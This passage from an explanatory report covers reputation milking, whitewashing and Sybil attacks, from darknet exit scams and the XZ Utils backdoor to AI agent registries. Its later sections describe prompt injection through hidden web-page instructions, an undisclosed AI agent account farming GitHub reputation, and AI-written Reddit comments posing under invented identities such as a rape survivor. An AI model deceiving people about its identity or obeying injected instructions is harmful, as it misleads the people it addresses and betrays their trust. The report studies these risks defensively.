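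These percentages depend on the set-up, so they are poor forecasts for a real site. New accounts were free, and a third of all sellers were determined attackers. But every buyer told the truth, and Kerr and Cohen did not try to tune the attacks. Each of the five systems still failed against at least two of the attacks.

### Sellers who vanish

Anonymous drug markets come close to a natural test of milking. People reach them through Tor, software that hides users' locations, and pay in cryptocurrency. A cheated buyer cannot sue, so buyers have to rely mostly on the seller's record. Agora, one of the largest of these markets in 2014 and 2015, held each payment in *escrow*, meaning it kept the buyer's money until the goods arrived. But some sellers made buyers release the money early, as *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) describes. A trusted seller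 who does this can take payment for several weeks of orders, ship none of them and disappear, which traders call an *exit scam*.

Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, measured something close to what a seller loses by betraying trust and starting again. In March 2015, Agora's main rival, Evolution, closed without warning, and many of its sellers had to open new accounts on Agora with no rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert recognised these sellers by the encryption keys they published for customers. The sellers' prices gradually fell by up to 9%, then recovered after 12 or 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needs to build a high rating. On average, they lost $4,800 in revenue. Agora also charged new sellers around $500.

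The loss is small for a busy seller. Even a 9% loss of revenue for the full 13 weeks would add up to only 1.2 weeks of revenue, and the true figure is probably nearer half of that because the gap opened and closed gradually. A seller who ships nothing keeps both the goods and the money. If the goods cost half their selling price, keeping two and a half weeks of prepaid orders is worth more than the loss. Real cheats lose somewhat more, because they cannot use their old key to win back old customers. Most of the protection in these markets therefore has to come from escrow, where sellers accept it.

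Most sellers still seem to deliver. In *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets*, Espinosa estimates that, for three types of drug on Hansa, another such market, the average chance that a randomly chosen seller would send the goods was over 83%. Janetos and Tilly estimate that a drop in rating from 5.00 to 4.99 reduces a new seller's expected future profits by about 2% if the seller is good and 11% if the seller is bad. Bad sellers tend to leave before their prices fall. In Janetos and Tilly's model, the market would have collapsed without ratings.

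Ratings are much less useful for predicting when a good seller will start cheating. In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) studied eight online anonymous markets between 2011 and 2023. Vendors with better feedback lasted longer, but feedback scores did not predict who would disappear in the short term. Vendors milking a good reputation before leaving would produce this pattern, since their ratings stay high until the end, but so would arrests and retirements, and the data can't distinguish between these causes.

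### When the market itself vanishes

Escrow protects buyers from sellers by having the market's operator hold the money, but the operator can then steal everyone's at once. Evolution's operators did this. They blocked withdrawals, blamed technical difficulties, and within a week took the site offline with about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth some $34 million. Eschenbaum and Liebert note that Evolution was the largest market of its day and known for its professionalism, and that traders took two or three days to begin to realise what was happening.

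Evolution's sales totaled about $44 million over 401 days, according to Cuevas and Christin's data. At a 5% commission, for example, the operators would have needed about 17 years of honest operation to earn what they stole. Large markets of this kind often last only a year or two before the police or the owners close them. The temptation to steal also grows with a market's reputation, because a trusted market holds more deposits.

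Other operators have done the same or tried to. Wall Street Market's operators tried to leave with some $11 million from escrow and user accounts, according to Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals*, which cites the US Department of Justice. Empire Market went offline in August 2020 and never came back. ReliaQuest recounts that a moderator answered the rumours by writing that "trust is earned over time" and that Empire had stayed loyal while dozens of other administrators were cheating.

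The operator of Incognito Market took at least $1 million in deposits, according to Bitdefender's *Incognito Market admin sentenced to 30 years*. In March 2024, Krebs on Security (2024) reported, the operator then demanded between $100 and $20,000 from each user. The operator threatened to publish the transaction records of anyone who refused. A trading history is valuable to its owner because others can read it, but these users' records also gave the operator a way to blackmail them.

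When there were penalties, courts imposed them. The Department of Justice announced that the operator of Incognito was sentenced to 30 years in prison and ordered to forfeit about $105 million. A co-creator of Empire received 40 years in October 2026, according to Paganini's *US Sentences Empire Market Co-Creator Over $430 Million Criminal Marketplace* (2026). Investigators first had to identify the people behind the pseudonyms, and they pursued them mainly for selling drugs rather than for robbing customers.

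### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

People can milk a reputation for reasons other than money. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of free programs for compressing files. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small improvement, and many more useful ones followed.

In spring 2022, accounts under names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over the work. These accounts had almost no other presence online. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project, mentioned long-term mental health problems, and said Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the official code directly and was publishing new versions.

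In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor that could have let whoever held the matching key control a vast number of computers. Jia Tan and other little-known accounts then pressed Linux distributors to adopt it quickly. In late March, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to XZ. By then, only test versions and a few fast-moving releases of Linux had included the backdoored version.

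The complaining accounts probably belonged to the same operation. If so, they were unusual Sybils, because they only had to make a tired volunteer feel that many people were waiting. They did not vote or praise anyone, and they needed no records of their own. Jia Tan's record was real and correctly showed a capable, helpful programmer, but it gave no evidence of what that programmer was planning.

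Jia Tan also gained power out of proportion to the work that earned it. Small repairs to a compression tool led to the ability to put new code on millions of machines, a far larger jump than the sticker seller's move from $1 to $2,000. The deterrence condition had little force either, because exposure destroyed a name that had taken only two and a half years of mostly part-time work to build. A government or a criminal group might well fund that much work several times over for such access. Projects can make this access less valuable by requiring a second person to check every release, but a volunteer working alone has nobody to ask.

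### Coming back under a new name

The name Jia Tan was no longer useful after March 2024, just as a seller's name stops being useful once complaints arrive. Whitewashing takes several forms on commercial sites because each site keeps records on more than one thing.

A barred seller can open another account. A seller whose product has collected bad reviews can delete its page and list the same item as new. Large shopping sites attach reviews to the product, so this may not affect the seller's own account. Relisting also removes the good reviews, so it helps the seller only when the bad reviews hurt more than the good ones help.

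A seller can also give a new product the reviews of an old one. Amazon lets sellers group variations of one product, such as the sizes of a shirt, and shows their reviews together. In 2023 the FTC brought its first case over misuse of this feature, against The Bountiful Company, a supplement maker. The FTC alleged that the company had merged new products with different, well-reviewed ones, so that the new products appeared to have thousands of good ratings. Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000. The FTC later proposed to ban the practice expressly in its rule on fake reviews but left that clause out of the final version.

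Spammers can start again by changing internet domains. Mail providers keep a record for each domain that sends email, so a spammer can use a new domain until filters catch up, then abandon it for another. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, publishes a list of domains that appeared within the last 24 hours so that mail servers can hold back their messages. The delay also affects legitimate newcomers, such as a new business sending its first newsletter.

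A small fee can sharply reduce how many names people register and discard. Until 2008, anyone who registered a domain could cancel it within five days for a full refund, and some companies registered millions a month to see which ones attracted visitors. ICANN then started charging for excessive cancellations, and cancellations fell by more than 99% within a year. Most of these companies wanted advertising income, so the case is better evidence that bulk registration is sensitive to price than that a fee would deter determined criminals.

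How often barred sellers return is hard to measure, because a site can count only the ones it recognises. Amazon says that it stopped 6 million attempts by bad actors to open selling accounts in 2020, and about 800,000 in 2022. These figures include repeated attempts by the same person and leave out attempts that succeeded. Eschenbaum and Liebert could follow sellers from Evolution only because those sellers kept their keys. *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023) reports that the vendors who keep their identity when they move to a new market are mainly successful ones with good reputations. A count that relies on keys would therefore miss sellers with something to hide.

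### Starting at the bottom

To discourage whitewashing, Sporas, a system that Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, designed for online communities, puts a new name below even the worst old one. Scores run from 0 to 3,000, and newcomers start at 0. Each rating *W* lies between 0.1 (terrible) and 1 (perfect) and changes the score *R* to

R + (1/θ) × Φ × R_rater × (W − R/3000).

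Here R_rater is the score of the person giving the rating, and θ sets how slowly scores change. The factor Φ is close to 1 for most users and drops to one half at the maximum score, which keeps the highest scores more stable.

Suppose θ is 10 and a seller has 1,500 points. A perfect rating from someone with 3,000 points adds about 150, and the same rating from someone with 300 adds about 15. A rating from a new account adds nothing, so a seller can't raise their score by creating fake accounts to praise themselves. Since the lowest rating is 0.1, even a seller whom everyone dislikes keeps a score above 0, where new accounts start, so nobody can improve their score by changing names.

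If everyone starts at 0, no score ever moves, as with Chatterjee and colleagues' cap for Wikipedia editors. Zacharia and Maes started users at 300 in their simulation.

Scores in that simulation came close to users' true quality after an average of 16 ratings each. This helps honest newcomers, but it also means a low starting score deters fraud less, because cheaters who start again lose less before they catch up. If a newcomer earns 10 less per sale for 16 sales, a new name costs at most 160, about half as much as when catching up takes 30 sales.

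### How long to remember

A site also has to decide how much old conduct should count. Suppose the score is a running average in which each new rating has a fixed weight. Suppose also that a seller with a perfect score cheats on every sale until the score falls below 0.80, then sells honestly until it is back above 0.95.

| Weight of each new rating | Frauds before the score falls below 0.80 | Honest sales needed to recover | Frauds as a share of all sales |
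|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 142 | 14% |
| 5% | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| 10% | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 10% if bad, 1% if good | 3 | 169 | 2% |

When new ratings count for more than old ones, the site catches a seller who builds up trust and then cheats after 3 frauds instead of 23. But old frauds also count for less, so the seller regains good standing after 17 honest sales instead of 142. The share of fraud barely changes across the first three rows of the table. An average that weights good and bad ratings equally tracks a seller's conduct over time, so anyone who can keep trading with an average of 0.87 or so can cheat on about one sale in seven.

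The rule in the last row breaks this link by making trust quick to lose and slow to regain, but it also penalizes honest people who are unlucky. A seller who gets a bad rating on 2% of sales would score around 0.83, close to the cut-off, compared with 0.98 under a plain average. Hoffman and colleagues describe the same trade-off in networks, where a brief connection fault can make an honest computer look unreliable and lose service.

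The rule also works only if newcomers start with a low score. With a starting score of 0, a new account needs 299 honest sales to pass 0.95, so an offender who needs 169 does better to keep the old account. With a starting score of 0.80, a new account needs 138, so the offender will abandon the old one.

Some early systems gave old ratings as much weight as new ones. Zacharia and Maes simulated a user who performed at 80% for the first third of their dealings and at 30% afterwards. Under a plain average of all ratings, which Amazon's auctions used at the time, this user would still score 55% after as many bad dealings as good ones. Zacharia and Maes report that their system, Sporas, adjusted in fewer than 20 ratings. That looks optimistic, because with their settings (θ of 30 and raters halfway up the scale on average), each rating closes about a sixtieth of the gap between the user's score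 and their current performance, or a little over a quarter after 20 ratings.

In *TrustGuard*, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) studied the length of a reputation system's memory. Their score combines a member's latest conduct, an average over past periods, and an adjustment for sudden change, which is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves. With one of their settings, a member with a perfect history drops from 1 to 0.6 after a full period of bad conduct, while a member with an entirely bad history rises from 0 to only 0.25 after a period of perfect conduct.

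In one simulation, attackers switched between good and bad conduct every ten periods. The simulation measured their net effort, meaning the good conduct they put in beyond what their scores credited, minus the bad conduct their scores hid. Under a simple scheme without the defences being tested, this effort was close to zero. With memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods, it was in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. The 15-period memory, which was longer than the attackers' cycle, therefore required nearly five times as much effort as the 5-period memory, which was half the cycle. When the system remembered ten periods, a member who had behaved badly for 100 could recover in another ten. An attacker who knew the length of the memory would match their cycle to it.

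To save storage, TrustGuard keeps recent conduct in detail and summarises older conduct over longer and longer stretches, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods. Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that this only postpones the problem, since anyone can wait longer than 256 periods. TrustGuard also assumes that digital certificates identify every member, which rules out whitewashing.

### Limits and deposits

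However long a site keeps a record of fraud, it can use that record only after a seller's first fraud. To reduce the takings from that first fraud, the site can limit how much money a seller holds at one time. Suppose every honest sale raises a seller's limit by a tenth of its price. The sticker seller's 100 sales, worth $100 in total, would raise it by $10, and reaching $2,000 would take $20,000 of honest sales.

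The limit has to cover all unfinished sales together, or the seller could take 20 orders of $100 at once. Basic Trunits works this way, because the same units of trust can't back two sales at the same time. The system's main weakness, apart from new accounts, is what Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. A shop that needs 500 units for its usual business may have saved up 5,000, so it can cheat with the other 4,500 and still have enough to carry on as usual. Forgetting does help here, since units that expire when unused can't pile up.

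Newcomers need some allowance to make their first sale, and if it is free, a cheat can collect it again with every new account. This is why attackers who changed names did so well against Basic Trunits. A deposit prevents this, because a newcomer who has put down $200 and may hold $200 of buyers' money gains nothing by running off with that money.

A deposit can also deter sellers who are about to retire, which a record can't, provided the site keeps it until the last buyers have had time to complain. Kerr and Cohen regard departing sellers as an extremely difficult problem that affects most systems. An established seller's deposit needs to cover only the part of the possible gain from cheating that exceeds the value of the seller's record. The veteran in the earlier example held 800 in prepaid orders and would lose 300 by starting again, so a deposit of 500 would be enough. A newcomer with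 one order of 40 needs a deposit of 40. Veterans may therefore need larger deposits than newcomers, even though buyers trust them more.

Deposits tie up money, which is harder on a small trader than on a well-funded fraudster. If a forfeited deposit goes to the complaining buyer, some buyers will claim that parcels they received never arrived. In Prost's publishing network, members stake reputation on their assessments of others' work, and the system destroys any reputation they lose, so nobody profits from another member's loss. A marketplace that destroyed forfeited deposits in the same way would leave defrauded buyers without compensation.

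### Recognising a returning seller

A site can also try to make a new name less valuable to someone it has barred, by working out that the new account is theirs. Amazon and eBay both suspend accounts that they link to barred sellers. The clues include a shared bank account, address, telephone number or device.

In the earlier example, a ban cost an established seller 12,500 if it could not be evaded and 300 if it could. If the site recognises half of returning sellers, the expected loss is about 6,400, assuming each seller tries only once. But if every attempt has an even chance of success, a seller willing to open five accounts has only about a 3% chance of failing every time, and the expected loss falls to around 680. The site therefore has to recognise sellers by something they can't easily change between attempts. Getting a new email address or wiping a phone takes minutes, but opening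 a bank account in another name usually requires an accomplice.

Linking accounts by shared details also implicates innocent people. Two sisters may share a laptop, a student may buy a second-hand phone, and one accountant may log in for 30 shops. If a site bars everyone connected with a barred seller, it will punish some of these people. Requiring several matching clues reduces that risk but lets more cheats back in. A fraudster can also buy an established account whose bank details and device history belong to somebody with a clean record.

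## What changes when the account holders are AI agents?

A site can sometimes recognise a barred seller who returns under a new name, because a bank account or address is hard to change. An *AI agent*, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using other software, may have neither. Its operator can start another copy in seconds, and each copy can open an account. The operator can also change how the agent behaves while keeping the same account.

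### What an agent's record is evidence of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning, the *harness* turns the model's output into actions and feeds back results, and the *scaffold* supplies tools, memory and outside services. The operator can replace any of these, or rewrite the agent's instructions, without changing the name on the account. If the operator rents the model from another company, that company may update it too.

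Suppose an agent has completed 500 translation jobs without a complaint, and customers always complain about bad work. If the agent hasn't changed, the record rules out a failure rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. If the operator swapped the model after job 490, only ten jobs were done by the present agent, and ten clean jobs can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. The other 490 are still useful as evidence about the operator, because an operator who ran one good agent may well test the next one properly. But a customer who sees only the total doesn't know about the swap.

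A sale can change an agent's behaviour just as suddenly. In Tadelis's analysis of traded business names, the buyer of a good name brings their own ability to the business. But the buyer of an agent gets the same competent program and can add one line to its instructions, such as an order to pass on customers' data. Outsiders can sometimes change an agent's behaviour without buying it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*. An agent with 500 good jobs on ordinary documents may never have processed a hostile one.

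A new copy of an agent runs on the same model and instructions as the original, so the original's record is good evidence of what the copy will do, even though the copy's own account has no history. But copying also multiplies the harm an agent can do before anyone complains. The seller in the earlier example took $2,800 in two weeks by making ten sales a day at $20. An operator whose 1,000 copies each take one $20 order an hour would take $20,000 in the first hour.

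One way to handle agents that change is to discount old ratings quickly. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an unrated agent has 0.5. Each rating loses half its weight every three days. Under Cairn's formula, an agent with 30 perfect ratings scores 0.93. If nobody rates it for 12 days, its score falls to 0.59, so an agent needs a steady supply of good ratings to keep a high score.

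In simulations, Cairn caught 95% of the agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Bad ratings also fade, so these agents came back into use until new ratings exposed them again. A strict rule against using low-rated agents made detection much worse, because agents that nobody used received no further ratings. When there were almost as many dishonest raters as honest ones, the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents, which is a serious weakness wherever new accounts are free.

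A system could instead reset an agent's record whenever the agent changes. This would require knowing when a change had happened, and an operator could clear a bad record by making a trivial change. Discarding only the good ratings would remove that incentive, but it would also discourage operators from improving their agents.

### Tying an agent to someone who can lose

An agent's record deters fraud only if someone who controls the agent stands to lose from the fraud. In the earlier example, a seller lost 300 by starting again under a new name. Suppose an operator runs 200 agents, each with a record worth 300. A fraud by one agent costs the operator 300 if buyers judge each agent separately, and 60,000 if they hold the operator responsible for all of them.

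Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a design for networks in which personal agents find and hire one another. It ties together the user responsible for an agent, the code the agent runs and an identity on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They point out that older systems such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with an operator who replaces an agent's code. The design also keeps separate reputations for separate subjects, so an agent can't use a good score in one field to gain trust in another. They have measured how much computation the proofs take and simulated the scoring, but they have not yet run a full network.

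Binding a reputation to an agent's code misses some changes in the agent's behavior. The code may stay the same while the agent reads a malicious web page, or while a model company updates the model that the code calls. Shared responsibility can also hurt careful operators, because if an outsider hijacks one of the 200 agents, the reputations of the other 199 suffer. New agents also benefit from their operator's good reputation, so any limit on what agents may hold has to apply to the operator as a whole. An operator could get around a per-agent limit by starting another thousand agents.

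All of this requires a way to tell which agents belong to whom. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

### A public registry with free accounts

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, has no such tie, and anyone may register an agent without permission. Its registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

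The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that the owner can sell. The token points to a file that describes the agent's services, and the owner can edit or replace this file. Ratings refer to the number, so they stay with it when the owner, the file or the agent's program changes.

The Reputation Registry lets any account rate any agent except one that it owns or operates. A rating is a number with optional labels, and it requires no proof that the two ever dealt with each other. The registry has no official score. It averages the ratings of whichever reviewers a reader selects, and the standard warns that including every reviewer invites Sybil attacks. Its designers expected others to build services that identify trustworthy reviewers. A third registry, meant for independent checks of an agent's work, had not opened on any of the three blockchains by mid-May.

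For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
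| Median cost of giving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. Even without fake ones, the ratings are hard to use because reviewers use different scales. Some score out of 5 and others out of 100, and several hundred ratings on Base record an agent's revenue in dollars.

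The registry accepts numbers of almost any size, so one rating can ruin an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A ceiling of 100 would stop such extreme ratings but would not make manipulation expensive. If an agent has five ratings averaging 80, an attacker can raise the average to 90 by adding five ratings of 100. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more top rating to reach 90. That rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, whereas the fake Amazon review in the earlier example cost the seller $10.75.

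The sums at stake are also small. Among the Base agents whose income Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

### How the study identified Sybils

A new blockchain account usually cannot act until someone sends it money for transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led back to the same source, even across different blockchains. They left out cases where the first money came from an automated contract, since many unrelated people may use the same one.

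Accounts funded from the same source do not necessarily have the same owner. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a company may give its customers their first few cents. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe the groups as candidates for coordinated campaigns. The test would also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source, so the true share of Sybils could be higher or lower than the share flagged.

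The largest groups behave in ways that would be very unlikely for independent customers, which supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings. These made up about three quarters of the ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of them gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then became inactive.

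Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the accounts that left them may therefore have been generating activity, perhaps in the hope of a reward, rather than promoting anyone. Either way, buyers see ratings from people who probably never used the service. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

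Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard limit influence per person or firm instead of per account. A registry could group reviewers by who funded them, cap each group's total weight, and bar each group from rating its owner's agents. This would not require anyone's name, but attackers would soon learn to fund their accounts from separate sources.

### Rating sellers by where buyers spend

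A plain average treats all reviewers alike, so it has no trusted starting point for telling honest ones from Sybils. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026), a design from researchers at the payments company Circle, starts from each buyer's own purchases. It uses payment records in place of ratings, so nobody has to write a review.

Suppose Alice's agent has paid a weather service $4 and is looking for a map service. Ben's agent has paid the same weather service $8 and a map service $8. Anduin links Alice to the map service in a chain through the weather service and Ben. In the simplest version, the map service's score is the maximum flow of money along such chains, which is $4 here because Alice has spent only that much. Many sellers then tie at the buyer's total spending, so the ranking is nearly useless. The version that Ramji and colleagues prefer counts Alice's $4 once for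 every buyer who links her to the map service. If Carol's agent has also paid each service $1, the score rises to $8.

Mallory can set up a fake map service and 1,000 fake buyers to pay it, and the money comes back to her. But those buyers are connected to Alice only if they also pay the weather service Alice uses, which is honest, so Mallory doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake seller's score cannot exceed what its fake buyers spent at services Alice already uses, however many fake buyers there are.

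The researchers tested this on 66.1 million payments that agents made through x402, a system for automatic payments over the web, between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers took 813 buyers who later paid a seller that was new to them, and checked whether each method would have ranked that seller first. They then calculated how much a fake seller would have to spend to reach the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

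| How the method ranks sellers | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in every top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| By number of buyers who share a seller with the user | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin is about as accurate as counting shared buyers, but an attacker must spend 23 times as much to reach first place. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. However, most of that spending came from a few large buyers, and a fraudster could target just those buyers. Reaching the top of the biggest buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. An attacker who has a use for the services that the fake buyers purchase loses even less.

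The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays. In a market where a typical sale is worth a cent, the attacker could run a cheap, good service for a while to win real customers. Fake buyers could then pay that service, which would link them to those customers for little more than transaction fees. This is called reputation milking, and payment records can't prevent it any better than ratings can.

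A payment is also weaker evidence than a good rating. About half of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and the ledger does not show whether the buyer was disappointed. New buyers get no help, because they have no past purchases. That may be the usual case for agents, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period made another payment in the following 30 days.

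### Capping what an agent can lose

A buyer who can't tell good sellers from bad can still limit the loss. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) designed a payment system in which each agent extends a fixed sum of trust to others. A payment goes through only if enough trust can flow along chains of links from the buyer to the seller, and the payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the outcome. A good report frees the trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller for the amount paid. A bad report destroys the trust, and if the buyer doesn't report by a deadline, the system frees it.

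Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $100 of trust to accounts Mallory controls. She can open 10,000 more accounts (Sybils), but every payment to any of them ties up part of the same $100, so honest buyers never have more than $100 at risk with her at one time. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed at the cap. Under a rule that set each seller's limit by its positive feedback, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of Sybils.

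New sellers start with no links, but they can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from a *trust root*, one of a few accounts that the system assumes to be honest. A seller who pays $50 to enter and then steals one $50 payment therefore gains nothing.

But the cap limits the loss at any one moment, not the total over time. If the buyer does not notice and report the theft before the deadline, the trust becomes available again. After ten unreported thefts, the cheat has taken $500 for a fee of $50. The designers acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services. A longer deadline catches more fraud, but it also ties up honest agents' trust for longer.

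Malicious buyers can also file false bad reports to destroy the trust between honest agents. AgentValve requires them to have paid honest sellers first. If the system allows chains of up to ten links, each dollar they have paid can destroy at most $9 of trust, so the attack is expensive but still possible.

AgentValve also blocks many honest payments while the market is young. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a test network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions. Even with their most generous settings, the system admitted only half of the sampled payments, and for 44% of the sample, no set of chains could have carried the sum. On much denser artificial networks, it admitted nearly all payments. A common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 to process on Ethereum, which is reasonable for a $50 job but far more than the value of the one-cent purchases that dominate the x402 data.

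### A contributor with 103 proposals

Agents also build records with people. On 1 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account called Kai Gritun. Within days it had opened 103 *pull requests* (proposed code changes) in 95 repositories. Maintainers accepted 23 changes across 22 projects, including some that many other programs depend on, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The GitHub profile did not say that the account belonged to an AI agent. That came out when the agent emailed Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket, to offer help with a database he maintains.

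The accepted changes were harmless and had passed human review. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. Socket concluded that the account was "reputation farming", making itself look trustworthy to gain income or influence. It warned that agents could now build in days the kind of reputation that took Jia Tan, who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, more than two years.

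This overstates how far the account got. It had one or two changes accepted in each of 22 projects, which is far short of the right to publish new versions of any of them. Jia Tan gained that right on another project by working closely with a single maintainer. The episode does show how little effort it now takes to build such a record. If each of the 103 proposals took a maintainer 20 minutes to assess, maintainers put in about 34 hours, while the agent's operator may have put in almost no time.

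In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes why ordinary job seekers are tempted to submit AI-generated fixes. Recruiters look at GitHub profiles, and a developer can ask an AI model to pick well-known projects, find faults in them and submit the fixes. An accepted fix used to suggest that its author understood the project and cared enough to spend an evening on it, but with these tools it shows only that the fix was good enough to accept.

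### Closing the door to strangers

Many projects have responded by asking more of newcomers. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub announced in February 2026 that maintainers could turn off pull requests or restrict them to existing collaborators. MacManus (2026) reported in *PRs NOT Welcome* that by September, projects such as tldraw and Flue were refusing all outside pull requests and using their own agents instead.

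The developer Mitchell Hashimoto built Vouch, a system in which people cannot contribute to a project until someone with standing there vouches for them. Maintainers can also "denounce" an account to block it. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes Hashimoto as saying that each project decides whom to vouch for and how. Projects can also combine their lists, so that a contributor trusted by one project is welcome at others, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*.

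When projects share lists of trusted contributors, honest people don't have to prove themselves repeatedly, but mistakes spread. If 50 projects pool their lists and each has a 1% chance of vouching for a particular impostor, the impostor has about a 40% chance of getting into all of them. Advogato, an earlier site for free-software developers, limited how many accounts could enter through one misplaced recommendation, but a plain list has no such limit. If projects also copy one another's denouncements, one maintainer with a grudge can shut a newcomer out of many projects.

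GitHub acknowledges that restrictions fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. The maintainers of OpenClaw chose to stay open to them. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral*, the maintainers looked for promising ideas in imperfect proposals and finished the work with the contributors, some of whom could not program and had used an agent. This approach judges a contribution without relying on the contributor's record, but it takes a great deal of the maintainers' time.

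Restrictions on strangers do not protect a project from accounts it already trusts. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that trusted developer accounts published both the malicious versions of XZ Utils and the packages that carried Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through shared software. Chiang argues that limits on outsiders reduce the number of poor submissions, but that projects still have too few people to review code and do not carefully control who may publish it.

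### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind because of a comment can award its author a "delta", and the forum shows each member's delta total beside their name. Members also collect "karma", Reddit's general score, from other users' votes.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView under invented identities, without telling the members. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and collected over 10,000 karma and more than 100 deltas, which members award to comments that change their minds. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their past posts. The researchers said they checked every comment before posting it.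 According to their unpublished draft, the comments changed minds three to six times as often as those of human members, and nobody on the forum said they suspected AI had written them.

The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and made it public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and said that its own systems had already caught many of them. The university reprimanded the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

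Unlike the Sybil ratings on ERC-8004, the deltas were genuine, since they came from people whose minds the comments had changed. But some of the accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and readers had judged their arguments partly on those claimed experiences. The deltas could not show that these identities were invented.

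## When is an identity check still needed, and how can it be combined with reputation?

University of Zurich researchers invented Reddit users who earned genuine deltas (awards for changing someone's view), so a better way of counting deltas would not have revealed that the users were fake. A check that each account belonged to a different person would at least have limited how many accounts the researchers could run. Many people who want honest communities still oppose such checks, for good reasons.

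### The case for verified names

Sometimes people have no record to consult. Most people who comment on a proposed regulation, for example, do so only once. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. An agency that wants to know how many people hold a view has to know that the comments come from separate people. Influence limits can't help, because they give newcomers almost no say and nearly every commenter is a newcomer.

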